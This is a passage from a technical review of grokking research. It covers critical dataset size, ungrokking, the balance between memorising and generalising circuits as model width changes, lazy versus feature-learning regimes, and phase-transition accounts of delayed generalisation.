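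Partial accuracy does not require evenly matched circuits. In the solvable model of Gning and Dohmatob, the core feature can come close to its correct strength while leftover memorisation through the nuisance features still delays or prevents a given level of test accuracy. This happens when the model has only just enough nuisance features to fit the training data exactly. Semi-grokking does occur, but because partial accuracy can have other causes, ungrokking is better evidence for a critical dataset size.

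### Thresholds that depend on the time limit

Later work has mostly confirmed that networks need a minimum amount of data to generalise, but much of it measures something different from *D*<sub>crit</sub>. Varma and colleagues define *D*<sub>crit</sub> in terms of the efficiency of finished circuits, whereas most other experiments stop after a fixed number of steps and report the smallest dataset on which a network had generalised by then.

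In *When Data Falls Short*, networks trained from scratch on modular addition and subtraction did not grok with 25% of the table or less, and the paper concludes that generalisation is impossible below that point. Its longest runs had 30,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues saw many networks generalise on 12% to 16% of a similar table, but only after millions of passes. The 25% figure is therefore better understood as the threshold for generalising within 30,000 iterations.

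The same paper got networks to generalise below its threshold by distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher. The teacher had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned arithmetic modulo 107 from 20% of the table, about 2,290 examples. Students trained on the same data without the teacher failed to generalise. A teacher's probabilities contain more information than a bare answer, so 20% with distillation isn't strictly comparable to 20% without it. But the result shows that these students could hold a generalising solution on that little data, and that they failed without a teacher because they didn't find it.

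A limit on training time may also explain an apparent conflict over weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* trained 384 configurations of simpler networks without attention for up to 150,000 steps. Fewer than 60% of the configurations generalised with a weight decay of 0.1, compared with nearly all at 1.0 or above. The paper conjectures that memorisation is a stable end state below a weight decay of about 1.0. The smallest dataset in the sweep was 30% of the table, far above the critical size that Varma and colleagues estimated, so the conjecture would contradict the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't matter.

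However, the paper's own fit gives a simpler explanation. The time to generalise was roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −0.64, so reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes generalisation take about 4.4 times as long. A network that generalises after 40,000 steps at 1.0 would need about 175,000 at 0.1 and would count as a failure. The paper also fits time to the amount of data, with a power of −2.04, so halving the data makes generalisation take about four times as long. This power law predicts a finite time for every positive dataset size, so it contains no critical size. It can't be extended down to the dataset sizes at which Varma and colleagues waited millions of passes.

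So and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the smallest tested size at which at least one run reaches a chosen accuracy within 50,000 updates. They note that it depends on the accuracy, the time limit and the sizes tested. In their alignment task, networks reached high accuracy fastest at an intermediate dataset size, so adding data above the threshold does not always help a network generalise sooner.

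In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) adjusted the initial weights and weight decay of simple language models to produce grokking, and report a critical dataset size in these models. The transition was smoother than in arithmetic, and the critical size grew with the model, as one would expect if larger models can memorise more.

### A proof that enough data keeps the generalising solution stable

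In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) derived a data threshold without comparing norms. In networks with one hidden layer, early in feature learning, training adjusts each hidden unit to increase an "energy" function that measures how well the unit's output predicts the right answers. When the training data includes every pair, each peak of this function in modular addition is a wave of a single frequency, the kind of feature a generalising circuit needs. Removing examples distorts the function, but Tian proved that the generalising peaks remain with high probability when the number of randomly chosen examples is of order *M* log *M*, where *M* is the modulus.

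The theorem gives the rate at which the threshold grows with the modulus, but not its exact value. Since the full table has *M*² pairs, the share a network needs falls roughly as (log *M*)/*M*. Doubling the modulus from 113 to 226 would multiply the number of examples needed by about 2.3, but reduce the share of the table by about 43%. In experiments with 2,048 hidden units and 20 seeds, the boundary between memorising and generalising followed this pattern across many moduli. The proof shows only that data above the threshold is sufficient for generalising, not that it is necessary. Tian's matching result for memorisation applies to an extreme case where all the training examples have the same answer.

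Tian attributes ungrokking to a change in the energy function. On a smaller dataset, the generalising peaks are no longer stable, so the weights leave them. The threshold is then the dataset size at which the generalising solution stops being stable, which may differ from the size at which both solutions are equally good. Near the boundary, the two kinds of solution can coexist. With *M* = 127 and 3,225 examples, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 found generalising features, while one with a learning rate of 0.005 memorised. The memorising solution had much higher energy, so the networks with lower learning rates generalised by staying near a lower peak.

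### The same amount of data, two outcomes

Varma and colleagues themselves report the result that is hardest to reconcile with a critical dataset size. A network that started from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started from a generalising solution ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If dataset size alone determined the strength of each circuit, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initialisation and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

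The factor of two is only a rough estimate. The 2,000 figure comes from a single semi-grokking run, in a range where many other seeds generalised completely, so part of the gap may come from an unlucky seed or unfinished training. The training loss provides firmer evidence. In every run of the ungrokking sweep, the network that started from a generalising solution ended with a lower training loss than one that started from random weights, so the random starts had either reached a worse solution or not finished training.

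Varma and colleagues observed both partial accuracy and dependence on the starting point. The two-circuit model can't explain this combination by itself, because it allows a lasting mixture of circuits only when κ is below 2 and a lasting effect of the starting point only when κ is above 2. The most likely explanation is that the pair of circuits varies between training runs. Training on the full table may produce a particularly efficient generalising circuit, which can persist when the network is then trained on less data, while a network that starts from random weights on 2,000 examples may learn a less efficient one. Each pair of circuits would then have its own critical dataset size.

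Another possibility is hysteresis, in which a system stays in its old state after another state has become better. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated it in a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. The weight-decay penalty on a feature grows as its strength to the power 2/3, which corresponds to κ = 3 in the two-circuit model. A network with random initial weights learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. A network that started with only one feature took about 5,500 passes to learn the other, although having both gave a lower loss. The better state also disappeared at a different weight-decay strength from the one at which the two states had equal loss.

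This is a good model of how a threshold can depend on history, but it varies weight decay instead of dataset size, and it has no memorising circuit. The network escaped the worse state because of the noise from training on small batches. Varma and colleagues used the full training set in every step, which removes that noise, and many of their networks still switched. Simple hysteresis also fits poorly with the loss comparison. If networks that started from a generalising solution were merely stuck in it, some should have had a higher loss than the networks that started randomly, and none did.

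Initial weights can affect how much data a network needs even without any competition from memorisation. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026), a single artificial neuron has to find a hidden direction from examples that pair each input with only the square of its component along that direction. The neuron needs about 6 examples per input dimension from random initial weights, and about a fifth as many from the best known starting point. Just above the threshold for random initial weights, the loss surface curves down only very weakly towards the right direction, so learning takes longer the closer the amount of data is to the threshold. A similar effect may explain why grokking time rises steeply on small datasets. Montanari and Wang proved their result for the shape of the loss surface early in training, and used a heuristic argument supported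 by simulations to extend it to the final outcome.

A claim that networks use one circuit above a certain dataset size is therefore incomplete unless it gives the starting point, the learning rate and the length of training. These details hardly matter far from the boundary, since a network with 390 examples ends up memorising even if it starts with a perfect generalising circuit. Near the boundary, there is a range of sizes in which different training histories lead to different circuits. Claims about crossover capacities need the same details. Researchers normally find these capacities by training networks of different sizes from scratch, which is equivalent to the 2,000-example measurement. A circuit that is slow to learn may already be more efficient in networks smaller than those in which it first appears.

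## How model size moves the balance between memorising and generalising

Varma and colleagues used networks of a single width, but Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) had already compared different widths in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps. At many points in training, test loss fell at first as width increased, rose steeply around the width at which the networks could fit the training data, and then fell again. They called this model-wise grokking, because a single network goes through the same sequence as it trains. They proposed that networks learn several patterns at different speeds, and that adding parameters has much the same effect as training for longer.

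In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) then added model size to the theory of competing circuits. They were early to claim that enlarging a network shifts the balance towards generalising. Their account combines two trends: a larger network can memorise more examples, and it needs fewer examples before it generalises.

### A map of model size and dataset size

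To measure how much a network can memorise, Huang and colleagues assigned a random answer to each of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113 and recorded the share of them that a one-layer transformer could fit. They gave *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* the same random answer, which left 6,441 separate answers to store. The share grew with the network's width and hardly differed between three random seeds.

They then trained the same kind of network on real addition modulo 113, with seven widths from 32 to 64, 11 dataset sizes from 2,000 to 4,000 examples, and 11 seeds for each combination. All the networks quickly fitted their training data. Networks of width 64 reached near-perfect validation accuracy with about 3,000 examples, while those of width 32 needed about 4,000. The trend continues in the networks of width 128 that Varma and colleagues trained, many of which generalised on about 2,000 examples or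 fewer, given enough time.

As networks grow, then, memorisation capacity rises and the critical dataset size falls, so the two curves cross. They divide the plane of network size and dataset size into four regimes:

| Regime | Amount of training data | Example | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | Width 8, 3,000 examples | Memorises part of the data, then partly generalises |
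| Ungrokking | Within memorisation capacity, below the critical size | Width 32, 2,600 examples | Memorises everything and does not generalise |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Width 32, 3,000 examples | Memorises everything, then partly generalises |
| Grokking | Within memorisation capacity, above the critical size | Width 64, 3,000 examples | Memorises everything, then generalises almost perfectly |

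Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" loosely here. The term implies that a network loses its ability to generalise, but their networks started from random weights and never generalised.

Progression and grokking both involve late generalisation, but Huang and colleagues give them different causes. A network in the progression regime can't store all its training answers, so the remaining errors push it to learn the rule, and its training and validation accuracy rise together. A grokking network has no training errors left, and weight decay moves it to the circuit that needs a smaller parameter norm. The norm should therefore rise in progression, where the network adds a circuit, and fall in grokking, where it replaces one. With 3,000 examples, the norm rose in networks of width 8 as they generalised and fell in networks of width 64. Not every narrow network generalised, and those that did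 began at very different times.

The opposite signs are good evidence that the two regimes differ, but weaker evidence about efficiency, because a network can start to generalise without its norm falling.

### Double descent as a sequence of switches

In double descent, test error falls as networks get larger, rises around the size at which they can just fit their training data, and falls again beyond it. Huang and colleagues explain this by holding the amount of data fixed and moving across the map from small networks to large ones. If there is less data than at the point where the curves cross, the networks pass from progression to ungrokking, then through semi-grokking to grokking. Small networks can't memorise all the data, so they partly learn the rule. Medium-sized networks can memorise it all, and they do so because memorising is more efficient than generalising. In large networks,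 generalising becomes more efficient, so they learn the rule.

They tested this with 2,600 examples and 15 widths from 4 to 100. Average validation accuracy rose with width at first, fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and rose again in wider networks. With 3,000 examples, accuracy only dipped, at widths between 28 and 36. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, the dip disappeared and accuracy increased with width, as it should if the data exceeds the crossing point and networks go straight from progression to grokking.

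Even the widest networks did not generalise fully on 2,600 examples. Huang and colleagues class them as semi-grokking, but some may have needed more training, since slightly wider networks in Varma and colleagues' experiments eventually generalised on less data. The averages would also be about the same whether each of the 11 networks generalised halfway or about half of them generalised completely.

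Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical dataset size and deepen the dip. They replaced *a* + *b* with (*a* + *b*)², still modulo 113, and trained on 3,000 examples. Validation accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which it had not done for plain addition with the same amount of data. They argue that the change doesn't affect memorisation capacity, because swapping *a* and *b* still gives the same answer. However, squares modulo 113 take only 57 different values, so each answer carries about one bit less information and should be easier to memorise. Easier memorisation would also deepen the dip, so the experiment doesn't show that the harder rule was responsible.

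Double descent can also arise without competing circuits. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated networks' effective parameters, a measure of how complex their predictions are, separately for training images and unseen images. Larger networks did not necessarily make more complex predictions on unseen images, which can explain why test error falls again. Earlier work had found the same in linear regression, which has no circuits to compete. The map implies the curve at 2,600 examples, but other explanations imply a similar one.

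### Adding a task that can only be memorised

Huang and colleagues also trained networks on two tasks at once. One was addition modulo 113, with 3,000 examples. The other was subtraction with random answers, which a network could only memorise, with between 3,000 and 6,000 examples. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. Each reported result is the best of three runs.

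The extra task prevented smaller networks from generalising on addition. Only networks about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition by itself reached substantial validation accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why large language models have emergent abilities that smaller ones lack, since a language model also has to memorise many facts while it learns general rules.

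The figure of 1,570 probably depends on the sizes tested. A standard transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights. With the tables that translate symbols into vectors and back, the smallest network in the experiment has about 64,000 parameters and the largest about 101 million, a ratio of about 1,570. The figure therefore seems to come from comparing the two ends of the range, and testing more sizes in between might put the threshold lower.

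Storage alone can hardly be the obstacle to generalising, although Huang and colleagues think that a network needs far more memorisation capacity than its data takes up before it has parameters to spare for it. At the rate of 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, storing all the answers to both tasks would take at most about 78,000 parameters, only slightly more than the smallest network has. Even if that rate is ten times too high for these networks, the largest one has over 100 times as many parameters as it needs to store the answers. Doubling the number of random answers also had little effect on the size at which generalisation appeared, which is odd if capacity was the limit.

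Interference between the tasks is a better explanation, and a follow-up experiment supports it. Huang and colleagues split each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, into one section used only for the additions and another used only for the random subtractions. Networks then generalised at a considerably smaller size. When the tasks share weights, weight decay may be unable to remove the memorised additions without damaging the memorised subtractions. Extra size could help by letting the network keep the tasks apart, even if it doesn't change the efficiency of either circuit.

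### Whether width changes efficiency

The map depends on the claim that memorising becomes less efficient relative to generalising as networks grow. Huang and colleagues didn't measure this or compare the norms of the two circuits at different widths, and no later study appears to have made that comparison. For simplicity, they told the circuits apart by validation accuracy alone, although Nanda and colleagues had already published a way to identify the generalising circuit from its internal structure.

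The efficiency theory doesn't supply the missing step either, because Varma and colleagues' argument about extra training examples has no counterpart for extra width. A wide network can reproduce a narrow one by setting its additional weights to zero, so the smallest norm that produces a given output can't rise as width increases. *Regularization Matters* (2018) includes a corresponding theorem that, for a fixed norm, the largest possible margin can't fall as width increases. The margin is the right answer's lead over the others on the hardest training example.

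That holds for memorising as well as for generalising, so the balance depends on which of them gains more. In the earlier illustration, where each stored answer adds *c* to the squared norm of the memorising circuit, the critical dataset size is *P*<sub>G</sub>²/*c*. If doubling the width reduces *P*<sub>G</sub>² by 40% and *c* by 20%, the critical size falls by a quarter, from 4,000 to 3,000, as in the experiment. The theorem also allows the opposite case, in which *P*<sub>G</sub>² falls by 20% and *c* by 40%, and the critical size rises by a third.

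Extra width gives a network room for more copies of a circuit, which might help the generalising circuit more than the memorising one, but nobody has shown that real networks use their extra width in this way. Measuring it would take little compute, since one could repeat at several widths the comparison of norms that Varma and colleagues made at width 128.

The closest existing measurement uses the local learning coefficient instead of parameter norm. This measure of complexity is lower when more of a network's weights can change without affecting the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated it in networks with quadratic activations. The final coefficient rose in proportion to width, even though networks of every width generalised. The coefficient for memorising solutions might rise even more, and parameter norm might behave differently,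 so the result doesn't settle whether greater width favours memorising or generalising.

The effect of width may also depend on the architecture. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that a network with one hidden layer needs only two sine units to add any fixed number of terms exactly. With the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the width has to grow in proportion to the number of terms. A network that is too narrow for the generalising circuit with one activation function may therefore be wide enough with another.

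### Faster learning and luckier starting weights

A wide network might need less data only because it learns faster. If training stops after a fixed time, faster learning lets networks generalise from smaller datasets, even if neither circuit's efficiency has changed. Learning speed might also explain model-wise grokking, because Davies and colleagues compared networks of different sizes after equal numbers of steps.

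*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* allows a rough estimate of this effect. In its fit, the time to generalise is proportional to width to the power −0.27 and to the amount of data to the power −2.04. Doubling the width cuts the time by only about 17%. For a fixed time limit, a network twice as wide needs about 9% less data, so the threshold would fall from 4,000 examples to about 3,650. Huang and colleagues saw it fall to 3,000, so learning speed would account for about a third of the difference. The calculation relies on three sizes of a different kind of network, with datasets mostly larger than those of Huang and colleagues, so the true share could be much larger or smaller.

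Narrow networks can also fail to generalise because ordinary training doesn't find a solution that would fit in them. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) trained networks without attention on modular addition. None of those with width 32 or 64 generalised within the time limit, but four out of five did at width 128, after an average of 333,000 steps. The paper then used the geometry of the networks' internal representations to control training. With this intervention, all five networks of width 32 generalised, in an average of 21,600 steps. Without it, the narrow networks would appear biased towards memorising on a map based on final accuracy. The intervention might have changed which circuit was more efficient, but it's simpler to suppose that it made the generalising circuit easier to find. The pattern was different in transformers, where all five of width 32 generalised without the intervention,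 and at width 64 it worked in only two runs out of five.

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) offer another reason why width could reduce the amount of data a network needs. They studied sparse parity, in which *k* of *n* switches control a light and flipping any one of the *k* turns it on or off. The network has to work out which switches matter from examples of all the switches' positions and the state of the light. In one version of their theory, each hidden unit starts out connected to a few switches chosen at random. A wider network is more likely to have a unit connected to all the relevant switches, and such a unit needs far fewer examples to identify them.

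Suppose 4 of 40 switches matter and each unit starts connected to 11 switches. About 1 unit in 277 starts connected to all 4 that matter, and such a unit needs roughly 48 times fewer examples, ignoring constant factors. Width helps because having more units makes it more likely that at least one starts this way. The chance is about 4% in a network with 10 units and about 97% in one with 1,000.

In about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000, Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. They found no range of sizes in which adding width hurt performance, whereas Huang and colleagues did find one with 2,600 examples. Wider networks also tended to do better on 16 real tabular datasets, though Edelman and colleagues describe those tests as preliminary.

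Lucky starting weights and efficiency partly overlap as explanations. In modular addition, a wide network may start with more candidate frequencies, and so be more likely to find an efficient generalising circuit. But extra width could also help it find a more efficient memorising circuit, and the gain might even be larger there, since the memorising circuit's norm varies more from seed to seed.

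### Later tests of the map

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend on real text. They trained transformers of 16 different widths, from 16 to 256, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using between 10% and 100% of about 21,000 reviews. Wider networks needed a larger share of the reviews to exceed 80% accuracy, and their average accuracy across all the dataset sizes was lower. Networks with more layers also needed more data.

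The setup may partly explain this result. To produce grokking, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 10 and used weak weight decay. They estimate that the time to generalise grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the initial weight norm to that of the generalising solution. Wider networks start with a larger total norm, so they need more time unless the solution's norm grows as quickly. A time limit could therefore make wide networks look worse here, just as it could make them look better in modular addition. The definitions also differ, since Zhu and colleagues look for the amount of data needed to reach a chosen accuracy rather than comparing the efficiency of two circuits. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that larger networks generally need less data.

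A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data does not necessarily do so. Song and Ye provide the closest recent test of the map's other curve, memorisation capacity. Many of their networks with well over the required capacity generalised without any delay. If capacity marked the start of grokking, these networks should have memorised their training answers first. Song and Ye explain the result by how fast each network memorises. Huang and colleagues had made the related observation that, with their larger datasets, networks could reach perfect training and validation accuracy while still in the progression regime.

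Increasing the number of layers has a less regular effect. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, four of five two-layer networks generalised, compared with none of five four-layer networks and three of five eight-layer networks. The eight-layer networks were also twice as wide, and they used residual connections, which carry signals around a layer, and layer normalisation to stabilise training. The two-layer and four-layer networks had the same width and basic design, but the four-layer networks had more parameters and generalised less often.

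## Fixed features or learned features as width grows

Making a network wider can also change whether its hidden units learn anything. A wide network may fit its training data while every hidden unit stays close to its random starting point, or it may fit the data by changing those units to suit the task. Which of these happens depends on both the network's width and how the designer scales its output as the width changes.

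### Why features can freeze

Take a network with one hidden layer of *N* units. Unit *i* has a weight vector *w*<sub>i</sub> and turns the input *x* into a feature, φ(*w*<sub>i</sub>·*x*), where φ is the activation function. The output is

*f*(*x*) = *s* Σ *a*<sub>i</sub> φ(*w*<sub>i</sub>·*x*),

where the output weights *a*<sub>i</sub> are of ordinary size and *s* is a fixed scale. The gradient of the output with respect to *w*<sub>i</sub> contains a factor *s*, so a step with learning rate η moves each weight vector by about η*s*. All *N* units then contribute to the change in the output, which is about η*Ns*². For the output to change by about 1, each weight vector must move by about 1/(*Ns*). There are two common choices of *s*:

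| Output scale *s* | Learning rate | Movement of each weight vector | At *N* = 100 | At *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*<sup>−1/2</sup> | Constant | *N*<sup>−1/2</sup> | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/*N* | Proportional to *N* | Constant | 1 | 1 |

With the first choice, a very wide network can learn its training answers by moving many units very slightly, which is called the lazy regime. With the second, each unit has to move a substantial distance at any width, so the features change. This is called the feature-learning or rich regime.

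In the lazy regime, the output is almost linear in the change in the weights, so the gradients at the start of training determine what the network can learn. The neural tangent kernel, *K*(*x*, *x*′), is the dot product of the output's gradients at inputs *x* and *x*′, and it measures how much a training step on *x*′ changes the output at *x*. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that with standard scaling and infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training and gradient descent becomes kernel regression, an older method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion that such a network learns no features. It argues that one can define features that do change during training, even though the change in each weight shrinks to zero as width grows.

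*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the same finite network can either keep its features fixed or learn new ones, depending only on the scale of its output, so neither regime requires infinite width.

### Two solutions to one regression problem

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking network first finds the fixed-kernel solution and later learns features that generalise. Their main example uses plain gradient descent without weight decay or other regularisation. The target is ½(β·*x*)², half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction β. Each hidden unit computes φ(*h*) = *h* + ε*h*²/2, and all output weights are fixed at 1.

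The output scale is *s* = α/*N*, where the experimenter chooses α. By the estimate above, each weight vector moves by about 1/α, so a large α makes the network lazy at any width. Setting α = √*N* gives the *N*<sup>−1/2</sup> scaling in the table. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² so that the output initially changes at the same rate for every α.

The other parameter, ε, controls how well the initial features suit the target. For an input with *D* components, the initial kernel gives linear functions a weight of 1/*D* and most quadratic functions a weight of 2ε²/*D*². (The paper's main text has ε instead of ε², but its appendix derives ε².) Kernel regression learns high-weight functions first and needs roughly *D*²/(2ε²) examples to learn the quadratic ones. With *D* = 100 and ε = 1, that is about 5,000 examples. There are 5,050 independent quadratic functions of 100 inputs,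 and the kernel does not favor the right one. A network that learns features needs to find only the direction β, which takes a number of examples proportional to *D*.

Between these two amounts of data, both solutions fit the training examples but only one generalises. The fixed-kernel solution is a weighted sum of comparisons with the training inputs, with one coefficient per input, so it is a good candidate for a memorising circuit. Unlike a lookup table, it can generalise if the kernel suits the task.

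In the experiments, test loss first rose as the network fitted the data with linear functions, which the target does not contain. After one or two thousand passes through the data, the hidden weights began to line up with β and the test loss fell. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Reducing ε also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final test loss, because the initial features were poor and the network had to learn better ones. The network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without delay with 500.

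Kumar and colleagues also changed the alignment directly by replacing the target with single functions from a list ordered from easiest to hardest for the kernel to learn. The network generalised at once on the first, grokked on the 70th and failed on the 100th. In another test, adding a small part of the final solution to the initial weights removed the early rise in test loss.

### Where this agrees and conflicts with efficiency

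Kumar and colleagues equate the lazy and rich regimes with the two families of circuits in Varma and colleagues' theory. Their account gives a reason why the generalising circuit is slow to learn, which that theory lacked. If the output scale lets a network fit its data with almost no change to its features, the network does not need to change them much early on.

Lazy training could also explain the effect of large initial weights, which earlier work had attributed to the norm of the generalising solution. In a two-layer network, laziness depended on the product of α and the square of the initial weight scale, so multiplying the initial weights by 10 has about the same effect as multiplying α by 100. Weight decay has the opposite effect because it forces the kernel to change. In one transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 eliminated grokking, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it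 back.

The two accounts conflict over why the network switches. Varma and colleagues argue that it switches to the generalising circuit because that circuit needs less parameter norm. But Kumar and colleagues found that the norm rose during grokking, both in the regression problem and in a network with 100 hidden units that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table. Neither network was trained with weight decay.

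The rising norm is stronger evidence against efficiency here than it would be with cross-entropy loss, because these networks minimised squared error. Squared error sets a definite target for each output, so all solutions that fit the training data exactly produce the same outputs on it, and their norms can be compared directly. However, the memorising networks had not yet fit the data exactly. In one modular addition run, the network's outputs were correct for every training question when its training loss was still about 0.06, and the loss then kept falling towards zero. Some of the extra norm may have come from moving the outputs closer to their targets rather than from a less efficient circuit. A fair comparison would need a purely memorising network with equally low training loss.

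Efficiency also explains ungrokking better than the lazy-to-rich account does. A network that has generalised has already left the lazy regime, and the lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why it would return to memorising when an experimenter removes some of the training data. The two explanations could easily both be right, with slow feature learning causing the delay and weight decay, where it is used, determining which solution lasts.

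### Whether transformers start out lazy

The evidence for a lazy first phase is weaker in transformers, which most grokking experiments use. Kumar and colleagues almost eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer by reducing α to 0.15. But they found that this transformer's loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation, even though it later grokked. They concluded that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation.

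Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, question whether α measures laziness in these networks. Dividing the learning rate by α² is the right correction for plain gradient descent on squared error, where the gradient grows with α². With cross-entropy, the gradient grows roughly in proportion to α, and AdamW, the optimiser normally used for transformers, makes step size nearly independent of gradient size. The correction then only makes the steps smaller. At α = 3, for instance, the learning rate is a ninth of what it is at α = 1.

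Singh and colleagues found that a larger α slowed grokking when they applied the correction, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts, but a *smaller* α slowed it when they kept the learning rate constant. Sweeping α in a transformer therefore can't show by itself that laziness causes the delay. They also found that the features changed continuously throughout training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) similarly reports that both the hidden representation and the final layer were improving before test performance did. It cites an earlier measurement by Zheng and colleagues in which the tangent kernel changed well before grokking.

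These results fit a looser version of the account, in which useful features develop slowly but never freeze. Tian describes a first stage in which the output layer of a two-layer network fits the training data using nearly random hidden features. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer is the remaining error multiplied by the output weights, so a good early fit leaves only a small gradient to train the hidden layer. Gning and Dohmatob's model involves no change of kernel regime, yet it also fits quickly and learns the core feature slowly. When the core feature's initial contribution is small, the delay grows with the logarithm of that contribution's inverse.

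### Grokking as a phase transition

The experiments so far follow one network as it trains. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, instead asked which features a network has after training settles. They added random noise to gradient descent with weight decay and assumed that training continues until the statistics of the weights stop changing. At this equilibrium, the probability of any set of weights depends only on its loss and its weight penalty, which makes training equivalent to Bayesian inference. Researchers can then calculate how the typical network changes with width, data or noise.

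Their first target is a linear function of the input's component along a hidden direction, plus a smaller cubic function of the same component. For each hidden unit, the theory tracks one number, the overlap between the unit's weights and that direction. It predicts three phases:

- Before the transition, the likeliest overlap is zero. The units can vary more along the hidden direction than along others, so some feature learning takes place, but their weights still follow a single bell curve and the network largely misses the cubic part.
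- In the mixed phase, overlaps close to 1 and −1 become as likely as zero. Some units specialise in the hidden direction and the others stay as they were.
- In the last phase, all the units have specialised.

The transition is called first-order because the new states appear at a distance from the old one, as liquid water does from vapour, instead of growing out of it gradually. The mixed phase exists because the remaining error drives units to specialise, and specialised units reduce that error. If too many units specialised at once, the advantage of specialising would disappear.

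What drives the network from one phase to the next is a quantity that Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction,

*u* = *n*²σ<sub>a</sub>² / (σ⁴*dN*),

where *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of inputs, *N* the width and σ² the strength of the noise. The constant σ<sub>a</sub>² sets the size of the output weights, whose variance is σ<sub>a</sub>²/*N* in the absence of data. With a cubic coefficient of −0.3, the mixed phase begins at *u* ≈ 30.2. For 700 units, 3,000 examples and 150 inputs, this corresponds to a noise strength of 0.18, and that is about where the transition appeared in ensembles of 200 trained networks. A fixed kernel would need around 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

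Since *N* is in the denominator, doubling the width halves *u*. Widening the network can therefore push it back into the phase in which its units don't specialise. Rubin and colleagues tested this with 600 examples and a larger cubic coefficient, training 50 networks at each of three widths. The networks of width 2,800 stayed in that first phase (the formula gives *u* of about 3.8), those of width 1,400 were just past the transition (about 7.5), and those of width 700 were well into the mixed phase (about 15.1). In the narrowest networks, the test loss dropped sharply late in training, as it does in grokking.

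The theory also predicts the transition for modular addition. For a network with 1,000 hidden units and the modulus 401, the mixed phase begins when the noise strength falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error shrinks by 30% in between. Width and noise affect the start of the mixed phase only through the product *N*σ⁴. At a noise strength of 0.175, the transition should therefore happen at a width of about 1,680, and wider networks should never form the periodic features the task requires.

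This is one of the few results that predict a crossover capacity from a formula, but it is less directly about grokking than the title suggests. The calculation replaces the training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes any difference between training and test performance. The modular addition network trains on the whole table, leaving no unseen examples to test it on, and Rubin and colleagues added an unusual extra weight penalty to make its equations solvable. Only the smaller experiment, with 600 examples, shows the late drop in test loss.

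Real training may also stop long before equilibrium. In Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network, the logarithm of the time needed to escape from a worse state is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Doubling the batch size could increase the escape time from 100 passes through the data to about 10,000. The capacity at which networks reach a new state in practice can therefore be quite different from the capacity at which that state becomes more likely. Their theory also predicts that extra layers raise the barrier between states and lengthen the delay, but they have not yet tested this on standard grokking tasks.

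### What is left of the effect of width

Huang and colleagues found that wider networks generalised from less data, so it is surprising that in the transition Rubin and colleagues describe, widening a network stops it from learning the right features. The likely reason is the choice of scaling. In their appendix, Rubin and colleagues introduce a factor χ that reduces both the variance of the output weights and the noise. The term responsible for feature learning is then proportional to χ/*N*, so if χ increases in proportion to width, the transition no longer depends on width.

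Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal-update parametrisation applies the same idea to deep networks. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the features change by the same amount at every width. For a network with one hidden layer, this is the 1/*N* scaling in the table above. If a switch from learned to fixed features disappears under this parametrisation, added capacity did not cause it. The original scaling made the network lazier as it got wider, and increasing α at constant width could have done the same.

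That is a serious objection to using the lazy regime as evidence for premise 3, that costs or learning speeds change with capacity at different rates. But width can still have an effect of its own. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) held the strength of feature learning fixed and varied the width of networks that learned a series of tasks. Wider networks forgot less of the earlier tasks when feature learning was weak and more when it was strong. In both cases performance approached a limit as width increased, so changes in width should matter most in narrow networks.

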